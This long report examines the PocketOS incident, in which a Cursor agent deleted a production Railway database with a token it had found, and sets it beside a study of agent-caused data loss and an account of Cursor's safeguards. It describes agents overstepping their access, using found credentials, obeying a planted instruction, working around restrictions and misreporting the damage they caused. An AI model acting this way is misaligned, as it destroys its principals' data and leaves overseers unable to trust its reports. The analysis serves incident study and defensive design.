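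The entries marked "probably" are inferences. Railway keeps the archive in a storage bucket, not on the volume, so deleting the volume should leave the archive intact. But the guide warns that only off-site dumps survive if someone deletes the project or the volume, so a customer shouldn't rely on the archive in either case.

Railway's guide presents automatic dumps as a way to get an off-site copy that "survives anything happening to the project", but its instructions place the bucket in that same project. A customer who followed them literally would have the arrangement that document8n was advised to avoid. The guide mentions storage outside Railway as an alternative, which is the better choice.

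At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, storing thirty daily dumps of 10 gigabytes each would cost $4.50 a month. The time it takes to check that the dumps work is a greater burden. Railway advises customers to restore a dump into a scratch database, compare the number of rows with production, and record how long the restoration took and how old the dump was.

Agents can manage some of these copies too. In September, Railway's command-line program gained commands that restore a database to an earlier moment and manage volume backups and their schedules (Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026)). The company presented them as tools for "humans and agents". The commands could speed up a recovery, but they also give an agent that can use a developer's login access to the backups.

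### Testing what decides the damage

In their November study, Kaya and two colleagues asked whether the damage from an agent's mistake in a database depends on the model, a guard in front of the database, or the database engine, the program that stores the data and carries out commands. The three researchers develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool. They cite PocketOS as one of three incidents behind the study. The agents in those incidents worked through hosting and infrastructure tools, whereas the experiments cover commands sent to the database itself.

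The researchers built a fictional shop with production and staging data and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. They counted a permanent loss if a protected record was missing or wrongly altered and the engine's undo features couldn't restore it.

In the first part of the study, a script made the mistakes and no model took part. The 22 mistakes included dropping a table, deleting every row and running a staging cleanup against production. The script applied them to four relational engines, PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, which all store data in linked tables. It repeated them under five permission setups:

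- the default account, usually an administrator
- an account with the least privilege that the vendor recommends
- the default account behind a simple list of forbidden commands
- the default account behind a stronger list
- the least-privilege account behind the stronger list

There were also two recovery setups, one with no preparation and one with the minimum backup described in each vendor's documentation. With the default account and no backup, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and engine caused permanent loss, but none did with the minimum backup.

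This result confirms that the vendors' recipes work, but it doesn't show that a company would recover everything. The researchers made each backup immediately after loading the data, and nobody added legitimate records before the mistake. A SQLite user who restored a day-old file would lose that day's work. On MySQL and MariaDB, one mistake created a new administrator account, which remained after the restoration.

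Restricted permissions were much less reliable. The least-privilege account prevented every loss from dropped tables and changes to table structure, but only a quarter of the losses from mass deletions and none from mass updates. The stronger list of forbidden commands prevented half of the mass-deletion losses and all of the mass-update losses. But the same people wrote the list and the mistakes in the same week, so the list would probably do worse against mistakes they hadn't thought of.

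None of the permission setups prevented the loss when the script ran the staging cleanup against production, because the cleanup used ordinary delete commands that the account was allowed to run. This is the study's closest match to the PocketOS agent's own description of its mistake.

### Live agents and uneven protection

The second part used live agents in 9,468 trials on nine engines. The agents ran on six small open-weight models, most with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, on a single laptop. They received ordinary requests, many of which had a hidden hazard, such as a request to free space on a nearly full disk. They had either the default account or the least-privilege one. None of these trials had backups prepared, so the study didn't test how well backups can undo a live agent's mistakes.

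The table gives the share of trials with permanent loss for the four main models. The researchers had also left a backup copy of the orders table beside the original. The last two columns exclude trials in which the agent destroyed only that copy.

| Engine | Any loss, default | Any loss, least privilege | Original records, default | Original records, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 15.5% | not applicable | 6.2% | not applicable |
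| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

Cassandra did best with the default account because it automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. The agents damaged protected data in 62 of its 432 trials, and these snapshots reversed every loss.

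Of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the default account, 215 destroyed only the backup copy stored beside the original. In 154 of these, the user had asked the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the backup wasn't on it. In the other 61, the agent deleted the backup to free disk space. The researchers conclude that a company shouldn't keep a backup in the same place and under the same account that an agent uses.

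Least privilege worked well where it blocked the damaging command. On Valkey, most losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted account couldn't run them. On PostgreSQL, it mainly protected the backup copy and left the loss of original records unchanged, because an application's account normally needs to delete rows. About half of the original-record losses there came from agents that followed an instruction planted in a customer support note. Some agents also got around the restrictions. In 6 of 36 paired disk-space trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the agent was not allowed to empty or drop a table and deleted rows from it instead.

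The agents did obey one explicit prohibition. In 612 trials, the user announced a code freeze, told the agent not to change anything and asked for a count of cancelled orders. No agent wrote to the database, but this was a fairly easy test because counting orders requires no changes.

### Found credentials and inaccurate reports

The researchers also planted an administrator's name and password in an application table. The agents never used them in the 288 trials of the task designed to test this, because they never came across the password. In 127 of those trials, they guessed at administrator accounts, and the engines rejected every attempt.

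Agents came across the password during other tasks in 106 of the 4,032 least-privilege trials and used it in 24. In 23 of those, the database engine had already rejected one of the agent's commands. Most of these agents used the password to make a schema change the user had requested, but two caused permanent data loss, one by dropping an entire MongoDB database. Crane says that his agent, after running into an access problem, also used a credential it had found, though nobody had asked for the deletion.

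Agents' reports did not reliably show what needed restoring. Of 739 trials with damage, at least 149 (20%) ended without a usable account of it. In 123 of these the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had reached its 15-turn limit. In at least 26 of the 616 written reports, the agent missed or denied the change. The number may be higher, since the researchers reread only the reports that their software had flagged. They advise comparing the database before and after an incident instead of relying on the agent's report.

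### How far the results apply to stronger models

The number of trials makes some of the study's percentages look more certain than they are. Each engine had only 36 distinct task wordings, and the main models usually produced the same outcome when they repeated a wording with different random settings. Several apparent benefits of least privilege are no longer statistically clear once the analysis accounts for this repetition. The researchers added the figures for original records and for found credentials after seeing the first results. The Cassandra figure also depends on a later replay in which they attempted recovery within seconds of the mistake. No independent person checked the scoring software.

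The results from the scripted part should apply to any model, because a command that drops a table does the same damage whichever model sends it. The rates for live agents may not, because the study tested no commercial agent products and none of the most capable models available, such as Claude Opus 4.6. A better model might understand the request and avoid the mistake. In the study, however, the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did no better than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. It lost protected data in 12.7% of its default-account trials, compared with 10.8% for the smaller model, but each figure comes from a single set of runs.

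Greater skill could also make some behaviour more dangerous. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the main models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks with the default account, so the trials are weak evidence of what a skilled agent would do there. The low number of found credentials is not reassuring either, because most of these agents never saw the password, and Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes searched for tokens when it lacked access.

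## The outage and the recovery of the data

PocketOS's software was down for a time after the deletion on Friday afternoon, then ran on three-month-old data until the recovery on Sunday evening.

### From the deletion to Railway's reply

Nobody has published the exact time of the deletion. The times below are in Utah time (six hours behind UTC in April), since PocketOS says it is located there. Crane may have been using Pacific time, which is an hour earlier, because PocketOS promised customers an update by "10:00a pst" in a notice on its website.

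| Utah time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume |
| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab publicly on X |
| Friday or Saturday | PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup |
| Saturday 25 April, morning | Renters arrive to collect cars, and rental firms can't find their bookings |
| Saturday, 12:14 p.m. | Crane's long post appears on X |
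| Sunday 26 April, probably after 6 p.m. | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |
| Monday 27 April | Cooper announces that Railway is working on a product called Guardrails |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes Abdelwahab's post, having already changed its API |

Two of these times are inferences. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID, and the ID in the link that sungkhum shared on Railway's forum corresponds to 18:14 UTC on Saturday. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, while the copy in Tom's Hardware is dated Monday. Both can be right if the Monday date is in UTC, because Monday in UTC began at 6 p.m. on Sunday in Utah.

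### What the thirty hours measured

The OECD's summary and IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) both said the outage lasted 30 hours, but that was how long Crane waited for an answer from Railway. Leib similarly wrote of a business in chaos for 30 hours. Crane invited the confusion by subtitling his post "A 30-hour timeline".

If Crane finished the post when it first appeared, thirty hours is too long even for the wait. Only a little over 24 hours had passed since noon on Friday in Utah, the earliest that "afternoon" could mean, or about 26 since noon on the East Coast. Crane also wrote that he had spent "the entire day" helping customers, which would be odd if he wrote it at lunchtime. He may have revised the text on Saturday evening, when thirty hours would have been about right, or he may have overestimated.

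How long the software was down is the hardest to determine. The downtime ended when PocketOS loaded the old backup, but Crane didn't say when that was. It was probably before Saturday morning, because he described rental firms that were missing three months of reservations, which suggests they were looking at old data rather than software that wouldn't open. But PocketOS's website notice still announced a "major outage" when a commenter called robertkarl quoted it, apparently on Sunday, in the Hacker News thread where Crane was answering critics as jeremyccrane. PocketOS may have left the notice up until it had recovered everything.

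PocketOS then ran on the three-month-old data until Railway recovered the rest, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS was without its current data for 48 to 60 hours if the deletion happened between noon and 6 p.m. on Friday and Crane's announcement came between 6 p.m. and midnight on Sunday.

Getting the recovered data into the live system may have taken even longer. PocketOS and its customers had been adding bookings to the old copy since Saturday, and the recovered database would not have included them. Somebody had to combine the two databases or re-enter the weekend's changes. Neither company has described this step, but it was finished by Tuesday, when Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data".

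### Renters without bookings

The deletion affected other small businesses most on Saturday morning. Crane wrote that renters were arriving to collect vehicles and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Reservations made in the previous three months and new customer sign-ups had disappeared.

Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories in Stripe (the service that processed the payments), linked calendars, and confirmation emails. The firms probably needed all three, because a payment record doesn't necessarily show which car a customer reserved or when they meant to return it. PC Gamer reported that Crane was up for two days straight.

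The old backup could also have misled the firms that relied on it. A booking made in January and cancelled in March would have reappeared as active. A car reserved in February would have looked free, so a firm could have promised it to a second customer. Crane didn't report any such mix-ups, but staff would have had to check for them before trusting the restored records.

Some PocketOS customers had subscribed less than 90 days before the deletion, so the old backup didn't include their accounts, but Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected the mismatch between Stripe's records and the restored database to take weeks to fix. It may also have affected hosts on Pocket Drives, the company's new rental marketplace. According to TechBuzz News, each host got a booking website and access to PocketOS's management software. If their accounts were in the same database, all of them would have been missing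 from the backup.

It is unclear how much PocketOS told its customers about the cause. In a notice on its website, PocketOS blamed "an infrastructure incident at one of our service providers". Robertkarl objected that PocketOS's own tooling had started the outage. Crane discussed the agent openly on X, but a rental firm that read only the notice would not have learned that an agent working for PocketOS had sent the deletion request.

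All of this comes from Crane, who was writing to put pressure on two suppliers. His description is plausible for a company whose customers use its software all day, but he did not say how many firms were affected, how many bookings were lost, how many renters were turned away, or how much the outage cost. None of the rental firms seems to have spoken publicly.

### Two days of waiting for a 30-minute recovery

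Crane told Leib that Cooper, Railway's chief executive, stepped in "the moment he found out" and had the data restored within 30 minutes. Cooper also said it took 30 minutes, but counted from when he and Crane connected.

The starting point matters because Cooper may have known about the deletion much earlier. In his post, Crane quoted Cooper's first reply on X but didn't say when it came. He later complained that Cooper "has not personally responded to this incident publicly", which seems inconsistent with quoting his reply to a public alert. Perhaps Crane didn't count one surprised remark as a response. On Monday, Cooper wrote of the incident "we saw yesterday", which suggests that he learned of it, or at least came to see it as urgent, only on Sunday.

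If the technical work took half an hour, Railway has not said what took up the rest of the two days. Crane sent his alert to two people's X accounts on a Friday afternoon. He didn't say whether he had also opened an urgent support request, but someone at Railway was evidently looking into it by Saturday, because he quoted the company as saying "We're investigating".

Whoever was investigating may not have known that recovery was possible. Railway's automated support had recently told another customer that the company had no snapshots of its own. An employee who believed the same and saw PocketOS's backups listed as unavailable would have had little to offer Crane. Cooper knew about the off-site disaster backups and could authorise their use.

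Railway had the means to recover the data, but it doesn't seem to have had a dependable way of getting a customer's emergency to someone who could solve it. While Crane waited, he suggested that Railway either knew the data was gone and was working out how to tell him, or had no means of recovery and was "scrambling to construct one".

### What PocketOS lost in the end

PocketOS apparently lost little or no data permanently. Crane and Railway agree that the data was recovered, and Tom's Hardware described it as restored "apparently in full". Crane had reason to complain if much was still missing, so his agreement is better evidence than Railway's statements. But nobody has published a comparison of the database before the deletion and after the recovery. If Railway restored it from a backup, any bookings made between that backup and the deletion would have had to be rebuilt by hand.

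The restoration couldn't give back the weekend's work or undo whatever went wrong at the counters on Saturday. But it recovered the missing accounts along with the rest of the data, so most of the predicted weeks of billing repairs were no longer necessary.

The recovery also seems to have ended Crane's quarrel with Railway. On Saturday he wrote that he was "appalled" by the company's response, that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel and that it was "documenting everything". On Sunday he thanked God for the recovery and said he had "always LOVED" Railway's service. By Wednesday, Cooper was telling Leib that he and Crane were working together on improvements to the platform. Crane never said publicly which company he might sue. Neither Leib nor Tom's Hardware mentioned a legal claim when covering the recovery, and no lawsuit seems to have followed. Crane may still have taken legal advice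 about Cursor, which had not helped him recover any data.

### Whether other customers can expect the same help

Railway doesn't normally offer this kind of recovery. About two months after the PocketOS deletion, a customer called persone950 reported in *Database Recovery* that they had deleted a production database by mistake, and asked for any form of emergency restoration, including "platform disaster recovery". The automated reply was "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions."

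This customer may not have lost anything. They had turned on Railway's point-in-time recovery, found no backups in it and deleted it. In its next reply, Railway said that both of their databases were running and contained data. When the customer copied data from one to the other and still couldn't log in, Railway opened the thread to other users and offered a $20 bounty for a solution. But the refusal came before anyone had looked into these details, and it was worded as a general policy.

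Under that policy, Railway would have turned PocketOS away as well. The deletion request came from PocketOS's machine with its valid token, and Cooper blamed PocketOS's agent. An agent's mistake and a customer's look the same from Railway's servers, so if Railway treated them differently, it would have to rely on customers' accounts of what had happened.

Railway told docrocket-mad, who had lost tables to an SQL command, that PocketOS's case was different because it had lost a whole volume. But antjanlaban had also lost a whole volume, through the same API command as PocketOS, and nobody in the thread about that loss offered to recover the data. Railway may have helped privately afterwards.

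The most obvious difference is that millions of people read about PocketOS. Crane's post had 4.5 million views within 48 hours, according to ServiceNow, and more than 6.8 million by the time Leib's article appeared. The attention probably helped Crane reach Cooper, though Cooper might have done the same for any customer who got through to him. A company can't plan on either, because most lost databases won't attract millions of readers and a chief executive can't personally handle every case.

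Crane proposed that hosting companies publish recovery SLAs, or service-level agreements, which are commitments about how quickly a provider will act. In a post three days later, Abdelwahab mentioned the disaster backups but made no such commitment and didn't say when a customer could ask Railway to use them.

The 48-hour undo that Railway added to its API makes this less important for deleted volumes. But Crane waited at least 48 hours for his data. A customer who lost a volume today and waited that long for support, without using the link in Railway's email, could miss the undo period.

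### PocketOS afterwards

On the Tuesday after the recovery, Crane told Leib that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day. He added that existing tools are built on the assumption that a human is in the loop, and asked what happens when there isn't one.

Crane seems to have kept his Railway account, since he opened the dashboard on camera for ServiceNow at its conference in early May. The interviewer, Sean Regan, asked him to show what he had changed, arguing that a setup that "can't survive the same mistake twice" hasn't been fixed. ServiceNow's article reports that "Crane showed me his answer" but doesn't describe it, leaving unclear whether the old token is gone and where PocketOS now keeps its backups. The recordings linked from *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* may show this.

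The company has received little or no news coverage since then. It is not publicly known whether it lost customers because of the weekend's disruption, or how its new marketplace has fared.

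## Written rules and enforced limits

When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, it was working under written rules from both Cursor and Crane. Cursor's were in its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, and Crane's were in the project rules. "Both safeguards failed simultaneously," Crane wrote. Many of his critics replied that a sentence in a prompt is not a safeguard.

### How rules reach the model

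A language model retains no information between requests, so each time Cursor requests a next step, it must resend everything relevant, including the system prompt, the project rules, the user's request, and the files and command output so far. Cursor describes rules as context "at the prompt level" and puts them at the start of this text.

The model then writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, picking each from the likely continuations. Its training makes continuations that follow the instructions more likely, so a rule against deleting things makes a deletion command less likely but still possible. Cursor's software then runs the command or holds it back according to the user's permission settings, which are separate from the project rules.

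Some rules never reach the model. Developers can set a rule to be included only for particular files, only when they call it up by hand, or only when it seems relevant to Cursor, and Cursor ignores any file in the rules folder that has the wrong extension. This probably wasn't the problem at PocketOS, since the agent quoted its rules when Crane asked for an explanation.

### What the two known rules covered

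One rule the agent quoted was "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" The other began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for commands the user explicitly requests. Git is a program that records successive versions of code. The rule's examples were a forced push, which overwrites a project's shared history, and a hard reset, which discards unsaved work.

The git rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion, because the agent sent its request to Railway with curl, not git. A person who understood the reason for the rule would have applied it to a production database too. The agent made this argument itself afterwards, calling the deletion "far worse than a force push". Crane overstated the agent's admission when he wrote that it had admitted violating every safety rule, since it had violated the purpose of the git rule but not its wording.

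The git rule probably came from Cursor. The agent attributed it to its "system rules", and Crane later referred to Cursor's own rule against destructive operations. He didn't say exactly which rule came from where.

Notebookcheck quoted the rule without the word "git", which turns it into a ban on all destructive commands. Crane shortened it the same way later in his post.

This makes it harder to interpret the best evidence about the rest of Crane's file. ServiceNow, whose interviewer saw the whole file, reported that it contained the rule against guessing and "a direct prohibition on running destructive commands without user request". If that is accurate, Crane had written a rule that plainly covered the deletion. But ServiceNow didn't quote the rule itself and may have been paraphrasing the git rule. ServiceNow mentioned no other rules from the file. The recording may show the exact wording.

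The rule against guessing did apply, if the agent really assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. But it is hard to follow. An agent tracing a failed login has to guess at causes all the time, and it can only obey the rule if it recognises that it is guessing. The rule also includes no alternative to guessing. A more useful rule would specify an action and a check, for example "before deleting anything outside this folder, list what uses it and wait for my approval".

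In jeremyccrane's Hacker News thread, one commenter suggested that the swearing made a destructive mistake more likely. Another, dustfinger, wished someone could replay the session with a calm, specific version of the rule, which nobody seems to have tried.

### The argument that rules are only advice

Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". ServiceNow put it as "A prompt is a suggestion. An engineering control is a wall." It was quoting from and building on the Hacker News thread, where a commenter called maxbond had made the argument in full. He used a distinction from workplace safety. A guard over a saw blade is an engineering control, while a sign telling workers to keep their hands away is an administrative control. His argument runs roughly as follows:

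1. A language model can produce any sequence of tokens, including a command that destroys a production database.
2. Instructions make that command less likely but can't rule it out.
3. Any failure that no strong engineering control prevents will happen eventually.
4. So an agent with enough access will eventually destroy production, however carefully its user writes the prompt.

The claim that any sequence of tokens is possible drew the most objections, and it isn't literally true. A commenter called 317070, who builds such models for a living, explained that the software usually discards all but the most likely tokens at each step, so most sequences can never occur. Maxbond accepted this but replied that a dangerous command looks almost the same as a useful one, so the filtering doesn't remove it. That is a good answer for PocketOS, because a command to delete a staging volume and one to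 delete a separate production volume would differ only in the identifier.

The claim that every unprevented failure will happen eventually is weaker. Another commenter, yongjik, pointed out that the molecules in a cup of water move at random, yet the water never boils by itself. Some events are possible but so unlikely that nobody needs to plan for them. If a written rule made a deletion that unlikely, a company could reasonably rely on the rule.

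The argument therefore depends on how often agents break written rules, which researchers have measured in a few settings. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, stating the task's limits cut Sonnet 4.6's rate of overstepping from 15.8% to 3.9%, and GLM-4.6's to zero in 76 scenarios. But by a common rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, or 4% here. Agents obeyed the code freeze in all 612 of Kaya and colleagues' trials, for which the same rule gives an upper limit of about 0.5%. The real uncertainty is larger because those trials repeated wordings and so weren't fully independent.

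Anthropic found that instructions helped Opus 4.6 in coding but not when it used a graphical interface. On this evidence, written rules are worth having, but nobody has shown that they make violations rare enough to ignore.

### What a small failure rate adds up to

Suppose that a company's agents get 100 opportunities a year to do something they shouldn't, and that each time they do it with probability *p*. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one violation in the year is:

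1 − (1 − *p*)^100

The table uses the two rates for Sonnet 4.6 and two much lower invented ones.

| Chance of a violation per opportunity | Expected violations a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (no written boundary) | About 16 | Over 99.9% |
| 3.9% (with a written boundary) | About 4 | About 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | About 1% |

The written boundary helps a great deal if violations are small and easy to undo, since it saves the company about twelve clean-ups a year, but it barely improves the company's prospects if a single violation could permanently destroy its data. The rate for destroying a production database is surely far below 3.9%, because Qu and colleagues also counted trivial violations. But a company would need that rate to be very low, and has no easy way to find out whether it is.

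Maxbond said the probability is hard to determine because it depends on everything in the context, so a rate measured on ordinary tasks may not apply to unusual ones. His impression, which he called anecdotal, was that agents tend to wreck production while debugging, when unusual actions seem justified. PocketOS's agent was trying to fix a failed login when it deleted the database.

A second safeguard helps because a violation then requires both to fail. If the written boundary fails 3.9% of the time and a person reviewing commands misses one bad command in ten, about 0.4% of opportunities end in a violation. Over 100 opportunities, the chance of at least one violation falls from 98% to about a third. The improvement is smaller if the two safeguards tend to fail together, for instance because a plausible-looking command also fools the reviewer.

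Enforced limits can't replace written rules altogether. A permission setting that blocks every deletion blocks even those the user would have wanted. Someone also has to think of a danger before they can build a limit against it, whereas a model can apply a general instruction to a situation nobody foresaw.

### Cursor's approval settings in April 2026

Cursor offered three main settings for commands at the time. JenC, a user of version 3.1, summarised them that month, and Cursor's *Terminal* listed the same three on 10 May, sixteen days after the deletion. "Ask Every Time" showed the user each command and waited for approval. "Run in Sandbox" ran commands automatically in a restricted environment that, by default, blocked network access and changes to files outside the project. "Run Everything" ran all commands without asking.

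Two Cursor pages gave different defaults for terminal commands on the same date. *Terminal* stated that the agent ran them in the sandbox, while *Agent Security* stated that they needed the user's approval. Either default should have stopped the agent's request to Railway.

The sandbox would have let the agent find the token, because it allowed reading files anywhere on the computer. But the request to Railway needed network access. When a user enabled that access in the standard way, Cursor allowed connections only to about a hundred listed addresses, such as GitHub's and Docker's. The list did not include Railway's.

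| Setting | Would it have stopped the request? |
|---|---|
| Ask Every Time | Yes, unless the user approved the command |
| Run in Sandbox with the default network settings | Yes, unless the user let the command run outside the sandbox |
| Run in Sandbox with all network access allowed | Probably not |
| curl on the list of pre-approved commands | No, because it would have run at once and outside the sandbox |
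| Run Everything | No |
| Plan Mode | It should have, but it was unreliable |
| File-Deletion Protection | No, because it covers files and the volume was at Railway |

Cursor also let users hide files from the agent by listing them in a file called .cursorignore. If PocketOS had listed the file containing the token, the agent might never have found the token.

A person who saw an approval prompt would have had a fair chance of catching the mistake. The prompt shows the full command, and "volumeDelete" would have looked odd to anyone expecting the agent to repair a login. But the command would not have shown that the volume held production data.

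### Why users loosened the settings

A developer might have loosened these protections because they were inconvenient. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, JenC found Ask Every Time "too annoying" and Run Everything unsafe, and wanted to get around the sandbox because so many things failed in it. In *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, another user was approving every command, and a reply advised switching to the sandbox.

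The sandbox could also cause problems. JenC's agent tried to set aside unfinished work with git, but the sandbox made the operation fail partway. The agent then deleted the failed copy without checking it, which removed a file that had taken JenC hours. JenC recovered the file by having the agent replay the chat. These details come from the agent's own report, but the incident resembles the one at PocketOS, where an agent also deleted something to get past an obstacle.

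Users could also be wrong about which protections were on. In February, a user reported in *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation* that the agent was running git resets without asking, although they had not pre-approved that command. The reply was that Cursor doesn't apply the list of pre-approved commands in sandbox mode, even though the interface misleadingly shows it as active. The user added that an earlier version had a separate setting requiring confirmation for such git commands, and asked why Cursor had removed it. The thread contains no answer. If the git rule in Crane's post did come from Cursor's system prompt, Cursor was by then relying on a written rule for a protection that users could once enforce with a setting.

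### Which setting Crane used

Nobody has published which setting was on when the agent sent the request. Crane doesn't mention it in his post. In his Hacker News thread, a commenter asked whether Cursor would send such a request without approval. Another user answered that it asks by default but that users can click "Always Allow". Crane replied to other comments but doesn't seem to have replied to that one. ServiceNow wrote that the agent "navigated around the controls that were in place", but didn't name any control in Cursor that the agent got around.

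The request may have gone through because someone at PocketOS had chosen Run Everything, pre-approved curl, opened the sandbox's network, or approved the command without reading it closely. Crane said he had followed all of Cursor's rules. If so, he wasn't using Run Everything, because *Agent Security* told users never to use it.

The remaining possibility is a fault in Cursor. In February, a user reported in *Sandbox shell command runs with network permission without asking* that a command had gained network access even though the settings required a prompt. The reply was that this "looks like a real bug", possibly connected to the user changing the run setting during the conversation. But *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working* describes a version from mid-May that wouldn't automatically run curl even for an address on Cursor's own list. If April's version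 was as strict, PocketOS had probably loosened its settings or approved the command. A screenshot of the settings page from the day of the deletion would help narrow down the cause.

### Plan Mode and Crane's list of earlier failures

Crane's post lists earlier cases in which Cursor's safety features failed. The most specific is from December 2025, when, in his words, a Cursor team member acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement".

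The original thread, *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025), supports Crane on the main points. A user had asked the agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, to deal with stuck processes on a remote machine. The agent deleted files, killed running processes and carried on after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Cursor's reply contains the words Crane quoted.

The evidence behind those words was weaker than his summary suggests. The detailed account comes from an incident report in which the agent, at the user's request, explained its own behaviour. In the same instruction, the user had also told the agent to get everything into the correct state to run, which is hard to do without running any commands. Cursor called this a critical bug in the same reply in which it asked for request IDs, a screenshot and confirmation that Plan Mode had been on. The thread closed with no further reply,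 so Cursor seems to have accepted the description before checking it.

The agent's report quotes Plan Mode's instruction as "You MUST NOT make any edits or run any non-readonly tools". If the quotation is accurate, Plan Mode was at least partly another written rule, although Cursor marketed it as a restriction. Carlos later reported, in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, that Opus 4.6 had changed a file while it was supposed to be planning. The reply called this a known issue and recommended starting a new chat, because the constraint is "more reliable at the start of a new session". That fits a written instruction, which can lose influence as the conversation grows, since a limit enforced entirely by software should work equally well at any point in a session.

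In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user also reported that Cursor had left Plan Mode by itself and carried out a half-finished plan, creating almost 50 unwanted files. In April 2026, Cursor still couldn't say when it would fix such bugs. If Crane's agent was in Plan Mode, he was relying on a feature whose faults Cursor had discussed in public.

The rest of his list is weaker. He mentions a user who lost a dissertation and a content system deletion that cost $57,000. Those cases may be real, but he names neither victim and doesn't say which model or settings they used, so readers can't tell whether a safety feature failed or the user had turned it off. Another item is an opinion piece in The Register, "Cursor is better at marketing than coding", which, judging by its title, criticizes the product rather than reporting lost data.

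Crane also quoted Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop" commands from destroying production environments. The word "can" would fit either an optional feature or one that is always on. Neither *Terminal* nor *Agent Security* used the name "Destructive Guardrails" in May. Cursor's *LLM safety and controls* similarly says that requiring approval for every command protects against "dropping databases". The approval step does provide that protection, but only for users who leave it on and read what they approve.

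### What Cursor has changed since

Cursor replaced its approval settings within five weeks of the deletion. Cursor's *Run Modes* dates the main changes to 22 and 29 May and doesn't mention PocketOS.

On 22 May, Cursor stopped offering Ask Every Time to new users. They can get the same behaviour by choosing Allowlist mode, which runs only pre-approved actions without asking, and leaving the list empty. A week later, Cursor introduced Auto-review and made it the recommended default. It runs pre-approved commands immediately and most other commands in the sandbox. Anything that can't run there goes to a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe. The classifier can allow the action, tell the agent to try another approach or ask the user.

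Auto-review would have had a good chance of stopping the PocketOS request. With the standard settings, the sandbox would have blocked the connection to Railway, and a classifier reviewing the command outside the sandbox could have recognized the deletion from the word "volumeDelete". If the agent had insisted, the user would have seen an approval prompt. But Cursor warns that the classifier can wrongly allow or block actions and is "not a security boundary".

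Users can steer the classifier with instructions in plain English, such as one requiring approval for every command that manages Amazon's cloud service. A Railway customer could write one about deleting volumes. A model still has to interpret these written rules, but it isn't the model working on the task.

Cursor also became more candid about the limits of these protections. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, recorded on 23 June that Cursor now described its pre-approved lists and classifier as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries. In May, Cursor had said something similar only about the lists. But it hasn't cleared up the confusion over the default. In September, it still wrote that terminal commands need approval by default, although Auto-review runs many of them without asking.

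By August, Cursor had added a setting, off by default, that makes the agent ask before reading files outside the project. It might have stopped the PocketOS agent from finding the token, but only if the token was outside the project folder. Crane has said only that the file containing the token was unrelated to the task.

None of these modes apply to Cursor's cloud agents, which run on separate machines and never ask for approval. Using a separate machine protects the files on a developer's own computer, but it would not protect a hosting account if the agent found a token for it in the code it was working on.

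## The agent's written confession as evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. He included the answer in his post, said it was verbatim and called it a confession. Apart from the deletion command, it is the only published part of the agent's output, so it has shaped most accounts of why the agent acted. Crane has not published the exact wording of his question, which could have steered the answer.

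The agent began by quoting the rule "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" and added, "that's exactly what I did". It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume's ID. After quoting the rule against destructive git commands, it told Crane that "you never asked me to delete anything". It wrote that it had decided on its own to "fix" the credential mismatch, when it should have asked first or found a harmless solution. It then wrote "I violated every principle I was given" and listed four failings: guessing, running a destructive action unasked, not understanding what it was doing, and not reading Railway's documentation.

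Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* remarked on the confession's messy punctuation and spacing, and a commenter in jeremyccrane's Hacker News thread took the missing spaces as a sign of fakery. But all three missing spaces come where a new paragraph or a list would start, so the line breaks probably disappeared when Crane pasted the text into X. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* describes the agent as having "exclaimed" the rule against guessing, but the agent was quoting its instructions.

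The confession also omits the token. Using a credential that nobody had given it for the task was arguably the worst thing the agent did before the deletion. Someone who read only the confession would conclude that the agent should have checked an identifier, but would not learn how it was able to delete anything at Railway.

### What the statements are worth

Some of the agent's statements describe things that left a record, others give causes, and the rest express fault.

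| What the agent wrote | What could confirm it | Other evidence in print |
|---|---|---|
| Crane never asked for a deletion | His prompts and any plan he approved | Crane's own statement |
| It didn't check the identifier or read the documentation | The session log | None |
| Its rules told it never to guess | The project rules | ServiceNow saw the rule |
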